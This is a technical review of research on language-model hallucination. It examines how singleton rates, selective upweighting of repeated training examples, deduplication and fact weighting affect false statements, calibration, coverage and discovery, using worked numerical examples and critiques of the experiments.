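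Repeating training examples doesn't change the missing mass, because the extra counts are not new draws from the source and carry no information about what the sample lacks. The singleton rate should therefore be computed from the original counts. If 4,000 of the 5,000 rows are singletons, the right estimate of the missing mass is 80%. If a random 312 rows then get an extra count, about 250 singletons drop out, and a recount gives 3,750 out of 5,312, or 71%, which is too low. Upweighting is part of the learning algorithm, and Kalai and Vempala's theorem assumes nothing about that algorithm. So Miao and Kearns are right to treat the singleton rate as constant in these runs, and the experiment separates the two quantities more cleanly than the sweeps did.

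### A world with two facts

To see what the extra counts do, suppose only two facts are true: actor A made film M1 with director B, and actor C made film M2 with the same director. The rows are A-B-M1 and C-B-M2. The source produces each row half the time, and the training data contain each row once.

As with the two James Cameron films, the bigram model can switch from one fact to the other at the shared director. With equal counts, it produces all four combinations equally often, including two false ones. If the first fact counts ten times, the model starts with A with probability 10/11 and picks M1 after B with probability 10/11, so A-B-M1 makes up 100/121 of the output. The table gives each statement's share of the output for these two cases and for one in which the first fact counts twice.

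| | True source | Counts 1 and 1 | Counts 2 and 1 | Counts 10 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-M1 (true) | 50% | 25% | 44% | 83% |
| A-B-M2 (false) | 0% | 25% | 22% | 8% |
| C-B-M1 (false) | 0% | 25% | 22% | 8% |
| C-B-M2 (true) | 50% | 25% | 11% | 0.8% |
| Hallucination rate | | 50% | 44% | 17% |
| Miscalibration | | 0 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The model with equal counts is perfectly calibrated. It gives each of the four statements a probability of 25%, so they form one group, and the average true probability in that group is also 25%. With counts of 10 and 1, there are three groups. The first fact has a true probability of 0.5 and a model probability of 0.826. The second fact has 0.5 and 0.008, and the two false statements together have 0 and 0.165. Miscalibration is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½(0.326 + 0.492 + 0.165), or about 0.49. Counting the first fact ten times therefore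 reduces hallucination from 20 statements in 40 to fewer than 7, but it makes the model miscalibrated.

The example illustrates the trade-off between hallucination and miscalibration, but it doesn't test the theorem's bound. The singleton rate is 100%, and with equal counts the hallucination rate and the miscalibration add up to only 0.5. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because for two training documents the error terms are greater than one and the bound guarantees nothing. There is also no missing mass, since both true facts are in the data.

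### The cost in coverage

The second fact is as true and as common as the first, but upweighting almost removes it from the output. It falls from one in every four of the model's statements to one in every 121, which makes it rarer than either falsehood. The first fact accounts for about 99% of the true statements that the model still makes.

The hallucination rate does not measure this loss of variety, because it counts only falsehoods. Taken to its limit, the method produces a model that only repeats A-B-M1. That model has a hallucination rate of zero and a miscalibration of 0.5, but nobody would want to use it. A fairer evaluation would also report how many different true facts the model produces in, say, 5,000 statements.

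Prompted recall error can also fail to show the loss. Suppose we give the model the first two items of each fact and let it fill in the film. If the two facts have equal counts, it is right half of the time on both. If the counts are 10 and 1, it is right 10 times in 11 on the first fact and once in 11 on the second, so the average is still one half. A model can therefore lose most of its ability to recall one fact while its average recall error stays the same. This matters for the fine-tuning results below, where a stable recall error is part of the case for the method.

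In the middle column of the table, a single extra count raises miscalibration from 0 to 0.44, close to its maximum, but lowers hallucination by only six percentage points. This happens because the definition of miscalibration averages over statements that the model considers equally probable. While the two true and two false statements are tied, they form one group and their errors cancel out. Once the tie breaks, each group is compared with the source separately, and none matches. This may be why miscalibration jumped at the first step in the film experiment and then hardly grew. In such a model, the amount of miscalibration is a poor guide to how much hallucination has fallen, even though the two curves move in opposite directions on the plot.

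### Whether 312 extra counts can halve hallucination

The reported size of the bigram effect is hard to reconcile with the described method. One extra count is a small change. If the 312 rows are a random choice from 5,000, the total count after any given item grows by 6.24% on average. A false row that gains nothing from the extra counts keeps, on average over the random choices, at least 1/1.0624 of its probability at each of its six steps. Over the whole row, that comes to

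> 1 / 1.0624⁶ ≈ 0.70

and the same holds for the sum over all false rows. The hallucination rate can therefore fall by at most about 30% on average, and the true fall should be much smaller, since many false rows do gain from the extra counts. A lucky choice of rows could do somewhat better than the average, but a fall of one half is a long way off.

Choosing the rows deliberately would avoid this limit, but the pseudocode in the 2025 version takes the first k training examples, which amounts to a random choice if the sample was drawn randomly. Another possible explanation is that the program added one to a probability instead of a count, since the pseudocode describes the model's stored numbers as counts in one procedure and as probabilities in the other. Each row has a starting probability of around 1/5,000, so adding one to 312 of them would make the model begin more than 99% of its output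 with the first item of a chosen row. That could well halve hallucination, and the curves would still return exactly to their starting values once one had been added to every row. This is only a guess about the program. If it is right, the bigram result is in the correct direction but comes from a far stronger intervention than duplicating 6% of the data once, and the loss of coverage is correspondingly large.

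### Duplicated examples in fine-tuning

A neural network doesn't store counts that can be increased, so in the fine-tuning experiments Miao and Kearns duplicated training examples instead. They fine-tuned a model on the synthetic biographies as usual until a chosen point, then added repeated copies of a small part of the examples to the data and continued training. Each time the model is trained on a copy, its weights are adjusted to make that text a little more likely.

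Duplicating every training example leaves a bigram model unchanged, but it changes a neural network because it amounts to training for longer. Experimenters therefore have to separate the effect of favouring some examples from the effect of additional training. In the ordinary runs, hallucination stayed high however long training went on, so more training alone would be unlikely to produce a large drop.

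For the best-known result, Miao and Kearns used T5-small and data with a singleton rate of 27.65%. They repeated 5% of the examples ten times from step 510 onwards, late in training (a step is one adjustment of the weights). Hallucination fell by about 40%, while prompted recall error stayed near its earlier level. They summarize this as a reduction of up to 40% without compromising accuracy.

That summary compares the model with itself before the change. In ordinary training, recall error keeps falling gradually, so a model whose recall error stays the same has missed the improvement it would otherwise have made. That loss should be counted as a drawback of the method.

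Showing 5% of the examples ten times each instead of once makes every pass through the data 45% longer. The extra computation is small for a short final phase of fine-tuning, but would be very large for the pretraining of a large model.

#### A third of the output

Much of the 40% could come from the model reproducing the repeated biographies. After the change, the repeated examples make up 0.5 out of 1.45, or 34%, of what the model trains on. If the model learns to reproduce this mixture, about a third of its output will be repeated biographies, and after so many copies it probably gets most of them right. If it hallucinates in the rest of its output exactly as often as before, its overall hallucination rate falls by about 34%.

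On this account, the model is no more reliable than before about anyone outside the repeated 5%. The two-fact example works the same way, with one fact displacing everything else. The calculation shows that a drop of about 40% is not evidence of wider improvement. It does not show that this account is true of T5-small, whose output may not follow the training mixture so closely. An experimenter could test for wider improvement by removing the repeated biographies from the output and recalculating the hallucination rate for the rest, and by measuring recall error separately for the people in the repeated and unrepeated examples.

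Miao and Kearns say the most significant limitation of their approach is that a model may become predisposed to produce the upweighted facts when it writes freely. They compare this with "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified a single internal feature. They advise anyone who uses the method to check carefully which samples they upweight. In a medical model, for example, repeating the records of common diseases could lower the measured hallucination rate but also make the model more likely to bring up a common disease when a rare one is correct.

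### Early and late repetition

The benefit depends heavily on the model and on when the repetition happens. In T5-small, late upweighting reduced hallucination by 40%. In both GPT-2 models, late upweighting increased hallucination, early upweighting reduced it by 8–10%, and upweighting both early and late had no effect.

These results fit badly with the paper's practical advice, which is to reinforce a small, targeted subset of samples during the final stage of supervised fine-tuning. In GPT-2, repetition at that stage had the opposite of the intended effect. This exception matters because GPT-2 is closer to today's systems than T5, the other model family tested. Like most current chatbots, GPT-2 has only a decoder, which predicts each word from the words before it. T5 has a separate encoder to read the input and a decoder to write the output.

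T5-small is also the smallest of the four models, with about 60 million parameters, while the two GPT-2 models have several hundred million. A smaller model may respond more strongly because a few repeated texts can take up more of its capacity. Because the four models differ in size, architecture and pretraining, the experiments cannot separate these explanations. In GPT-2, a gain from early repetition and a loss from late repetition seem to cancel out, but small differences between training runs could produce the same pattern.

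In the short research note *Thoughts on the monofact rate*, Africa (2025) was enthusiastic about the link between theory and experiment but thought the empirical validation needed more work. The validation used n-gram models that were basically toys and one neural model with 220 million parameters, and Africa advised trying bigger ones. The published version tested somewhat bigger models and the results became more mixed, which is a good reason for caution about a model a thousand times larger.

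### The significance tests

The paper's introduction says that selective upweighting significantly reduced hallucination in six of eight cases, but the tests behind this statement measured miscalibration rather than hallucination. Miao and Kearns sorted statements into bins by the model's confidence, calculated the miscalibration in each bin, and compared the values before and after upweighting with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of numbers and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.

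A significant result means that the pattern of miscalibration across the bins has changed. Upweighting is meant to change this pattern, so the result confirms that it had its intended effect on calibration, but does not establish that the model produced fewer falsehoods. The test is also non-directional, so the result could be just as significant for a model that hallucinated more, as GPT-2 did after late upweighting.

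Treating the bins as data points is also questionable. The test assumes independent observations, but all the bins describe one model, and their probabilities must sum to one, so one bin's probability can rise only if others fall. The experimenter also chooses the number of bins. Finer bins provide more data points and can make the same shift look more significant, even without training another model or generating more statements.

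A direct test would measure the hallucination rate itself over several training runs, each with a different random choice of repeated examples. If a model generates 1,000 biographies before the change and 1,000 after it, and half of the first batch are false, sampling alone gives the difference between the two rates a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. On these assumptions, the 40% reduction in T5-small would be 20 points, which is far too large to be sampling noise, so the effect is real for that run at least. The 8% reduction from early upweighting in GPT-2 would be 4 points, which is less than two standard errors even before adding variation between training runs. It could easily be due to chance, so it most needs a direct test.

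### Why repetition might work

According to Miao and Kearns, upweighting concentrates probability in the high-confidence bins and suppresses low-confidence predictions. Hallucinations become rarer because they mostly come from low-confidence statements. This explanation is sensible and agrees with the theory, in which a calibrated model's false statements are drawn from many unseen possibilities that each have a little probability.

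The binned measurements show that calibration shifted, but they do not by themselves show that the shift caused the drop in hallucination. Testing that would require counting the false statements in each bin before and after the change, to see whether the low-confidence bins lost falsehoods or the high-confidence bins just filled up with copies of the repeated texts. The GPT-2 models provide a further check. If late upweighting moved probability towards confident statements in those models too, and hallucination still rose, the explanation is incomplete, because a model can also be confidently wrong. For instance, a model that has half-learned a repeated biography might confidently attribute that person's employer or university to other people.

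In the two-fact example, upweighting moves probability from a group of uncertain statements to one confident statement, as the explanation requires, but it also leaves a true statement, C-B-M2, with the lowest probability. The model has low confidence in what it has seen least often relative to everything else, which includes rare true statements as well as invented ones. Any method that suppresses low-confidence output will therefore remove some of both.

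The method may also do harm outside the kind of fact that Miao and Kearns tested. They note that developers remove duplicates from training data mainly to prevent overfitting and help a model generalize, and that too much duplication could impair rule-based reasoning, such as working out that 17 + 38 = 55 or counting the letter R in "blueberry". A model should learn the procedure for these tasks and gains little from seeing one answer repeatedly. They leave open whether upweighting helps or harms such abilities, and say that their results for structured biographical facts may not carry over to other kinds. Their broader claim that deduplication is not universally beneficial is therefore well supported for a small model that recites biographies, but it is untested for a general-purpose model. Other groups have found that heavy repetition can damage a model.

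### Repeating only the singletons

As future work, Miao and Kearns propose comparing random upweighting with a targeted version that repeats only singleton facts. The rationale is that repeating an already frequent fact wastes effort, because the model has learned it with high confidence. At a singleton rate of 27.65%, about 72% of the training examples state a fact that occurs at least twice, so random upweighting mostly repeats such facts.

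The proposal would answer the objection about coverage, since it would spread the emphasis over the facts that a model is most likely to leave out. But it may not reduce hallucination. In the two-fact world, nine copies of A-B-M1 and one of C-B-M2 give an 18% hallucination rate, the same as the nine-to-one *Titanic* mixture. If we count the singleton ten times, the counts become nine and ten, the hallucination rate rises to about 50%, and the singleton's share of the output rises from 1% to 28%. If we instead count the common fact ten times as heavily, the counts become 90 and 1, the rate falls to about 2%, and the singleton's share falls almost to zero. In a bigram model, overconfidence about common facts reduces fabrication, and repeating the singletons removes that overconfidence by evening out the counts.

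A neural network need not behave like this, because it can use everything earlier in the biography, including the actor, when it generates the director. It may store singletons badly after one exposure, in which case more copies would directly reduce its errors about those people. It would produce fewer falsehoods about people missing from the data only if it generated the repeated singletons instead.

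The targeted version would also require more computation. At a singleton rate of 27.65%, repeating every singleton ten times makes each pass through the data about 3.5 times as long, compared with 1.45 times as long for the random 5%. A developer could repeat only some of the singletons, but would again have to decide which people the model should favour.

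## Other experiments on repeated data and heavier weighting of facts

No other group appears to have tried selective upweighting and then counted the model's false statements. Several groups have repeated training data or given facts more weight in training, and most report some kind of harm. Whether this harm counts against Miao and Kearns depends on what each group measured, and few measured the hallucination rate.

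### Giving facts more weight

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, report that the more weight they gave to facts in training, the more falsehoods their models accepted, which looks like the opposite result.

Each of these models is a membership tester, which generates no text. It takes a statement and returns a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the statement is on a list of known facts. A hallucination here is a high score for a statement that isn't on the list. Because every fact is in the training data and the model is allowed to reject everything else, there is no missing mass, and Kalai and Vempala's theorem gives no reason to expect errors.

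The errors come from limited memory instead. One might expect a model that can't store the whole list to forget some facts, or to be unsure of all of them. Guo and Li prove that neither is the best use of a limited memory when facts are rare among plausible statements and cross-entropy is the penalty. The ideal model gives all facts the same high score. It gives some non-facts a score of zero and the others exactly the score it gives facts. The share of non-facts that get the high score, q, depends only on b, the number of bits the model stores per fact:

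> q = 2^(−b)

With one bit per fact, the model misclassifies half of all non-facts as facts, and with ten bits, about one in a thousand. Bloom filters, which programmers use to check quickly whether an item is on a list, also produce false positives. They store only a compressed fingerprint of the list, so they accept every item on it and some others that happen to match.

For the experiment, Guo and Li drew 15,145 random strings of 15 letters to serve as facts. They trained two-layer transformers with 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 parameters, which is 0.58, 1 and 2.18 parameters per fact. Each training step used all the facts and an equal number of new random strings as non-facts, with this penalty:

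> λ/(λ + 1) × average penalty on facts + 1/(λ + 1) × average penalty on non-facts

They set λ to 0.25, 1, 4 and 8, so at the highest setting a mistake about a fact counts eight times as much as a mistake about a non-fact. After 30,000 steps, they scored all the facts and 200,000 non-facts.

As predicted, some non-facts ended up with the same high scores as the facts. Raising λ improved recall but led to what Guo and Li call a "sharp rise in hallucination". They plot the scores but don't report the share of non-facts accepted. For λ = 1 and λ = 4, they give the least memory that could produce the measured penalties, 1.612 and 1.313 bits per fact, in runs where facts made up 0.3% of all strings. The formula converts these to false-acceptance rates of about 33% and 40% for an ideal model with the same penalties, which are not counts of accepted strings. An increase of seven percentage points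 for a fourfold weight is too small to call sharp, although the plots also cover more extreme weights.

The rate rose even though λ doesn't appear in the formula, because training determines how much memory the facts get, and models trained with a higher λ stored less about each fact. The weight also changes the scores. For an ideal model, the high score that minimizes the penalty is λ/(λ + q), which is 75% for λ = 1 and 91% for λ = 4 at the rates above. If facts and non-facts come up equally often, 75% of the strings with the high score are facts at λ = 1 (1 out of 1.33), so the model is calibrated. At λ = 4, the model is 91% confident about strings of which only 71% are facts. Heavier weighting therefore makes the model overconfident, as selective upweighting does, but here overconfidence comes with more errors instead of fewer.

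The pattern also appears in a larger model. Guo and Li fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with two billion parameters, to recognize 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs (the numbers that identify books). They trained only a small add-on to the model, with at most 208,896 parameters. In all of these runs, the scores carried 14–22% more bits per fact than the theoretical minimum. In one ISBN run with λ = 1, they carried about 3.44 bits per fact, which implies a false-acceptance rate of roughly 12–14%. All the experiments used a single random seed, so small differences between settings may be noise.

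### Accepting a falsehood and producing one

Both findings can be true, because a model can accept a falsehood that it would never produce. There are about 1.7 × 10^21 strings of 15 letters, and a model could mistake a third of them for facts without producing any of those errors. If it produces only the 15,145 strings it has learned, its hallucination rate is zero even though its false-acceptance rate is 33%.

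The interventions also differ. Guo and Li used λ to raise the weight of all facts equally, relative to falsehoods that they showed to the model and labelled as false. The selective upweighting of Miao and Kearns favours a few facts over the rest. Their training data contain no labelled falsehoods, so extra weight on one biography can only reduce the probability of other text the model might write.

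Still, the membership test suggests a risk that Miao and Kearns did not measure. After upweighting, a model might write fewer false biographies but agree more readily when a user suggests the wrong employer for somebody. One could check this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to true and altered biographies before and after upweighting. Guo and Li advise developers to emphasize the rejection of non-facts during training. Duplicating true statements can't do that, because it adds no examples of false ones.

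### Replaying a whole corpus

*Forking* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a sudden form of overfitting in a language model trained on the same text several times. An AI agent trying to improve NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, had added an n-gram memory to it. This memory is a table that holds a learned vector for each recent combination of two or three tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds it into the network. During the first pass through the text, the model improved on both its training text and held-out text. When the second pass began, the training loss kept falling but the held-out loss stalled or rose, and the gap widened in steps at the start of each further pass.

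Without the table, the same network trained on the same repeated text developed only a small gap, so replay alone did not cause this. Rare contexts contributed most of the additional gap, and Yu and colleagues explain this in terms close to the missing mass. If a phrase occurs only once in the corpus, the corpus contains only one of its possible continuations. Each pass makes that continuation more probable and all the others less probable. The table makes this worse by letting the model fit each phrase separately, with little correction from similar phrases.

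To test the explanation, Yu and colleagues left a random 2% of three-token contexts out of the training loss from the second pass onwards. The gap for these contexts grew by 0.007 nats during that pass, compared with 1.018 nats when they were included. A gap of one nat means the model gives the correct next token about 2.7 times as much probability in its training text as in new text. Each context's gap therefore comes from repeating that context, not from the rest of the training.

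A model can have a higher loss on held-out text without making more false statements. A model that moves probability away from continuations it hasn't seen produces fewer new statements, which is what Miao and Kearns want for arbitrary facts. But most sentences in ordinary language are new and acceptable, so the same shift makes the model worse at writing anything its training text doesn't contain. Repetition could therefore reduce invented birthdays and damage general ability at the same time.

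The replay results also complicate the explanation for why upweighting works. In the network without the table, replay raised the average probability of valid continuations that never appeared in the training text from 0.013 to 0.06. T5 and GPT-2 have no n-gram table either, so repetition may not lower the probability they give to unseen statements the way it does in a bigram model. But Yu and colleagues replayed everything equally, so they didn't test what happens when a few examples get most of the repetition.

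Repeated data is a greater concern in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because developers often train on small fine-tuning datasets several times. Yu and colleagues took a model with an n-gram table and a gap of 0.214 nats and trained it for five passes on small corpora. The gap grew to 2.463 nats on more text of the original kind, 0.924 on code and 0.678 on mathematics. Freezing the table reduced these gaps to between 0.158 and 0.341 nats.

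### The case for removing duplicates

Developers had good reasons to remove duplicates from training data before anyone proposed adding some back. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that one 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on two cleaned versions, one with near-duplicate documents removed and the other with repeated passages of at least 50 tokens removed.

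When a model trained for one pass on the original data generated text without a prompt, 1.9% of its tokens belonged to long passages copied from the training data. Training on the two deduplicated versions reduced this to 0.19% and 0.14%. The models trained on those versions predicted new text at least as well overall, and in some cases their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was up to 10% lower. Deduplication also made evaluation fairer, since 4.6% of C4's validation documents had a near-duplicate in the training set, and a model can score well on those by memorizing.

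Deduplication was common practice by 2022. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes an open model with 20 billion parameters, lists GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 as the only larger models known not to use it, though some developers had disclosed too little about their data to tell. The paper recommends deduplication even where neither the loss nor test scores improve, because deduplication reduces leakage of training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms that models trained on deduplicated data memorize less, but notes that filters efficient enough for very large datasets miss some duplicates.

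Overfitting was another reason. Hernandez and colleagues studied it in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), they found that duplicates can make training unstable and lead to poor generalization. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that a model keeps learning from repeated text, but the harm from overfitting grows faster than the number of repetitions. The harm rises more steeply for larger models and for smaller amounts of unique text. This suggests that heavy repetition may work poorly for large models, though the experiments repeated the whole dataset instead of a chosen 5%.

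Rewording repeated texts may not stop them from degrading training. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that, as models become more capable, texts with the same meaning but different wording increasingly produce the same adjustments to the weights, and can harm training just as exact copies do.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), models with 146 million parameters had a higher loss on ordinary C4 text when trained on a deduplicated version of C4 than when trained on the original. This seems to favour keeping duplicates, but much of the difference could come from the test, because ordinary C4 validation text includes near-copies of the training text. Lee and colleagues found that their models trained on deduplicated data did worse on those near-copies and about equally well on unique documents.

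### Duplicates and false statements

These studies measured copying or prediction error, neither of which shows how often a model states something false. Lee and colleagues say they did not investigate the negative consequences of deduplication. They mention that some tasks, such as answering questions without looking anything up, require memorization.

The two lines of research disagree most directly about copying. Lee and colleagues counted any long passage that matched the training data as a problem, even if it was harmless or useful. Miao and Kearns count a copied biography as a success, because everything in their training data is true. If repetition makes a model recite more of its training data, the model will look worse on Lee and colleagues' measure and better on Miao and Kearns's, so the findings of both groups can be correct.

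The most relevant recent evidence on factual errors is in *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025), which studies false answers that a model gives with high confidence. Each question that produced such an error had, on average, 27 other similar training questions with an identical answer. Removing similar data raised accuracy from 93.2% to 96.2% and reduced the rate of confident errors by 62–79%, depending on how it was calculated. This large effect is in the opposite direction from that of selective upweighting, but the questions were similar rather than identical, so the harm may come from models confusing one question with another. Removing similar questions also makes the remaining ones easier to tell apart. The measure is closer to prompted recall error than to the hallucination rate. Confident errors also fell with longer training on the same data, so repeated exposure itself was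 not the cause.

The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) cites a machine translation study in which removing repeated sentences and noisy translations reduced hallucination. This is weaker evidence, because bad translations can cause errors without any repetition. A hallucination in translation is also a different kind of mistake, usually output that doesn't match the source text.

### What the challenge to deduplication can claim

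Miao and Kearns say that their results challenge universal deduplication policies. The results do support the view that an example should not automatically be limited to one copy, but the experiments tested adding copies during fine-tuning, not removing duplicates from a pretraining corpus. A developer could remove every accidental copy first and then repeat a chosen set of reliable examples. GPT-3's developers had already done something similar by giving high-quality sources extra weight, so limiting each example to one copy was never quite a universal practice.

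The theorem doesn't provide a stronger argument, because deduplication doesn't raise the theoretical minimum by turning repeated facts into singletons. Removing all duplicates from the ten birthday sentences leaves seven, each stating a singleton fact, so the measured singleton rate rises from 50% to 100%. But the missing mass doesn't change, so one has to count singletons before changing the data, as with upweighting. Deduplication may still change the model's calibration or how well it stores facts.

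Deduplication also leaves many repeated facts in place. A sentence that gives somebody's birthday is much shorter than 50 tokens, so a filter for long passages misses it, and ten newspapers that report the birthday in their own words still provide ten exposures. Filters for near-duplicate documents are riskier because they could delete facts that appear nowhere else. Some of the matches that Lee and colleagues show are pages built from one template with different details, including two Wikipedia articles about different awards.

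Testing the challenge would require training the same model on original and deduplicated text and comparing the hallucination rates, which nobody appears to have done. The three versions of C4 would be a good starting point. An experimenter could train a model on each, have the models write statements about people, check those statements against a reliable list, and report results separately for facts whose number of exposures changed and facts whose number did not. For now, the case against deduplication rests on the mixed results from T5 and GPT-2.

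## Singleton rates in scientific training data

Uzunoglu and colleagues set the singleton rate directly in models much larger than T5 and GPT-2. They fine-tuned two openly available models, gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI, about 20 billion parameters) and gemma-3-12b-it (Google, about 12 billion), on data from materials science and genetics. They mainly wanted to know whether singletons help a model make discoveries, meaning correct answers absent from its training data. A model that gives answers absent from its training data also gets some of them wrong, so they also measured hallucination, but only for gpt-oss-20b and only in materials science.

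### The two tasks

In the materials task, the model reads a description of a material and gives its chemical formula. The description lists the elements in the material (its chemical system) and some properties, such as stability. In the published training examples, it also lists the positions of the atoms without identifying the element at each one. One example names boron, cerium and magnesium and gives eight positions, and the correct answer is CeMg₆B. The data come from the Materials Project, a database that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory launched in 2011 and that has more than 650,000 registered users (Berkeley Lab, 2026).

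In the genetics task, the model reads a 200-letter DNA sequence and a desired change in the sequence's activity in three cell types. It must name the edit that produces this change, such as replacing the letter at position 100 with a C.

Uzunoglu and colleagues built training sets with singleton rates from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. They trained the models in two stages:

1. The model learned to answer directly from 10,000 materials or 20,000 DNA examples. For each singleton rate, they drew three such sets independently.
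2. The model then trained on another 4,000 examples with the same singleton rate, this time with a written chain of reasoning before each answer.

Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, wrote the reasoning. It received the correct answer and had to derive it without proposing alternatives or mentioning that it had been given the answer. The models therefore learned from reasoning that always reached a firm conclusion, which may have made them more likely to argue for a wrong formula. Claude wrote the reasoning this way at every singleton rate, so this effect is unlikely to explain a trend across the rates.

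### Singleton systems and singleton facts

In the materials task, a singleton is a chemical system that appears exactly once in the training set, whereas in the theorem it is a fact that appears exactly once. Water (H₂O) and hydrogen peroxide (H₂O₂) both belong to the hydrogen–oxygen system, so a training set with one example of each has a singleton rate of 0% by the task's definition and 100% by the theorem's. If a training set never repeats a database record, nearly all of its facts are singletons in the theorem's sense, whatever singleton rate the experimenters set for chemical systems.

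The prompt also names the chemical system, so the model never has to guess it. The experimenters varied how often a system appears in the questions, but the theorem is about how often a fact appears in the data. Kalai and colleagues' definition for prompted models is somewhat closer, since they count a prompt as a singleton if it appears exactly once. But a prompt that lists dozens of atomic coordinates is almost always unique, so their definition would also give a rate near 100% for every training set.

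DNA sequences have no natural grouping comparable to chemical systems, so Uzunoglu and colleagues call a sequence a singleton if no other sequence in the training set overlaps with it on more than 150 of its 200 letters. A singleton rate of 0% means every sequence overlaps this much with at least one other, but overlapping sequences can have different correct edits.

Uzunoglu and colleagues set the singleton rate by hand, so their training examples are not independent draws and the rate may not be a good estimate of the missing mass. Suppose a source contains ten equally common systems and a training set has four examples. If the examples are four different systems, the singleton rate is 100% and the set lacks 60% of the source. If they are two systems that each appear twice, the singleton rate is 0% and the set lacks 80% of the source. The set with the higher singleton rate has the smaller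 missing mass, which is the opposite of what the estimate implies.

The same reversal is possible in the real data. A set of 10,000 materials covers 10,000 systems at a singleton rate of 100% and at most 5,000 at a rate of 0%. How much of the database each set leaves out also depends on how common the chosen systems are. The theory could still apply if each training set were a fair sample from its own source, but the held-out materials came from the same database snapshot for every singleton rate.

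### Room for correct guesses

Kalai and Vempala's theorem relies on a regularity assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Since nearly all unseen statements are false, a model could almost never discover a true one under this assumption. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for chemistry. Aluminium ions usually have a charge of +3 and oxide ions a charge of −2, so a chemist who had never seen a formula for aluminium oxide would consider Al₂O₃ much more likely than AlO₇.

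Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore divide all possible statements into three groups:

- **Observed statements** appear in the training data.
- **Candidates** are unseen but plausible. Given the training data, each has a probability of being true between α and β, two constants between 0 and 1. This group is called the frontier.
- **Arbitrary statements** are all the other unseen ones, and the regularity assumption still applies to them.

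When a model generates candidates, some turn out to be true and others false. Let γ be the average probability that a candidate is true, weighted by how often the model generates it. Then

> expected discoveries / expected hallucinations = γ / (1 − γ)

where both quantities refer to the frontier only. Suppose that 60% of a model's candidates each have a 10% chance of being true, and the other 40% each have a 35% chance. Then γ is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.2, and the ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The model should make one discovery for every four hallucinations. If γ is 0.5, it should make one discovery per hallucination.

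Uzunoglu and colleagues conclude that a model that makes discoveries must also hallucinate at a proportional rate, but their formula follows directly from the fact that every candidate is either true or false. It holds whether or not the model is calibrated, and it doesn't include the singleton rate. The proportion is also fixed only while γ stays the same. A model that learns more chemistry can choose better candidates, which raises γ, so it makes more discoveries with fewer hallucinations.

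The singleton rate enters through two further theorems, which give an upper and a lower bound on the share of a model's output that consists of discoveries:

> expected discovery ≤ β × (singleton rate + miscalibration + √(3 ln(3/δ)/N))

> expected discovery ≥ α × (1 − ρ) × (singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/N))

N is the number of training examples. The second pair of brackets contains the 2024 bound, and δ and m mean the same as they did there. The new symbol ρ is the share of the model's unseen output that falls outside the frontier, where almost no statements are true. Both theorems also assume that no group of equally probable statements contains both a candidate and an observed statement.

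For example, let α be 0.1, β 0.4, ρ 0.5 and miscalibration 0.1, with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, and ignore the term with m. Discoveries should then make up between 1.7% and 25% of the output at a singleton rate of 50%, and between 0% and 9% at a singleton rate of 10%. A model with a discovery rate of 5% in both cases would satisfy both theorems, so the theory allows discovery to rise with the singleton rate but doesn't require it. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate in practice, so their experiments test the direction of the effect and not the numerical bounds.

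### Hallucination on unseen materials

Hallucination rose with the singleton rate when gpt-oss-20b had to identify materials held out from the same database snapshot as its training data. Discoveries rose too, as Uzunoglu and colleagues had expected from the theory. They plot the hallucination rates without listing the values, so this result mainly shows the direction of the change.

The model answers prompts about materials it has not seen, so these rates are neither hallucination rates in the theorem's sense nor prompted recall errors. The test also requires an exact match, so a real compound of the right elements counts as wrong if it is not the one the prompt describes.

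Uzunoglu and colleagues define unseen output as the sum of discoveries and hallucinations, so a wrong formula copied from the training data is not a hallucination. On held-out materials, every correct answer is a discovery, so if discoveries became more common, wrong answers as a whole became less common. The rise in hallucinations must then have happened because the model copied fewer wrong formulas from its training data and invented more.

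The way the training sets were built could produce this change. At a low singleton rate, the model has seen several formulas for each system and can mistakenly repeat one of them for a new material from the same system. At a high rate, it has fewer formulas to repeat, so its wrong answers are more likely to be formulas it hasn't seen. The model with the higher singleton rate gives more correct formulas, even though it also hallucinates more.

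The model also gave more formulas it had never seen as the singleton rate rose when tested on its own training examples. These formulas were all wrong, because the training data contained every correct answer. Missing mass therefore cannot be the direct cause. More likely, the model learned its examples less well when they covered more systems and each system appeared less often. This could also explain part of the rise on held-out materials.

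### Materials added later

The training data come from the database's 14 November 2024 snapshot. The main test set consists of formulas that first appeared in the database after that snapshot, taken from the 25 September 2025 snapshot. On this set, hallucination fell as the singleton rate rose.

| Test materials | Unseen output | Discoveries | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | rises | none, by definition | rise |
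| Held out from the same snapshot | rises | rise | rise |
| Added to the database later | stays at 98–99% | rise | fall |

Each entry describes the change as the singleton rate rises. For the later materials, almost every answer was already a formula outside the training data, so unseen output could barely grow. A discovery rate ten points higher then implies a hallucination rate about ten points lower. The ratio of discoveries to hallucinations must also have changed. If discoveries rose from 10% to 20% of all answers while unseen output stayed at 98%, the ratio would more than double, from 10:88 to 20:78.

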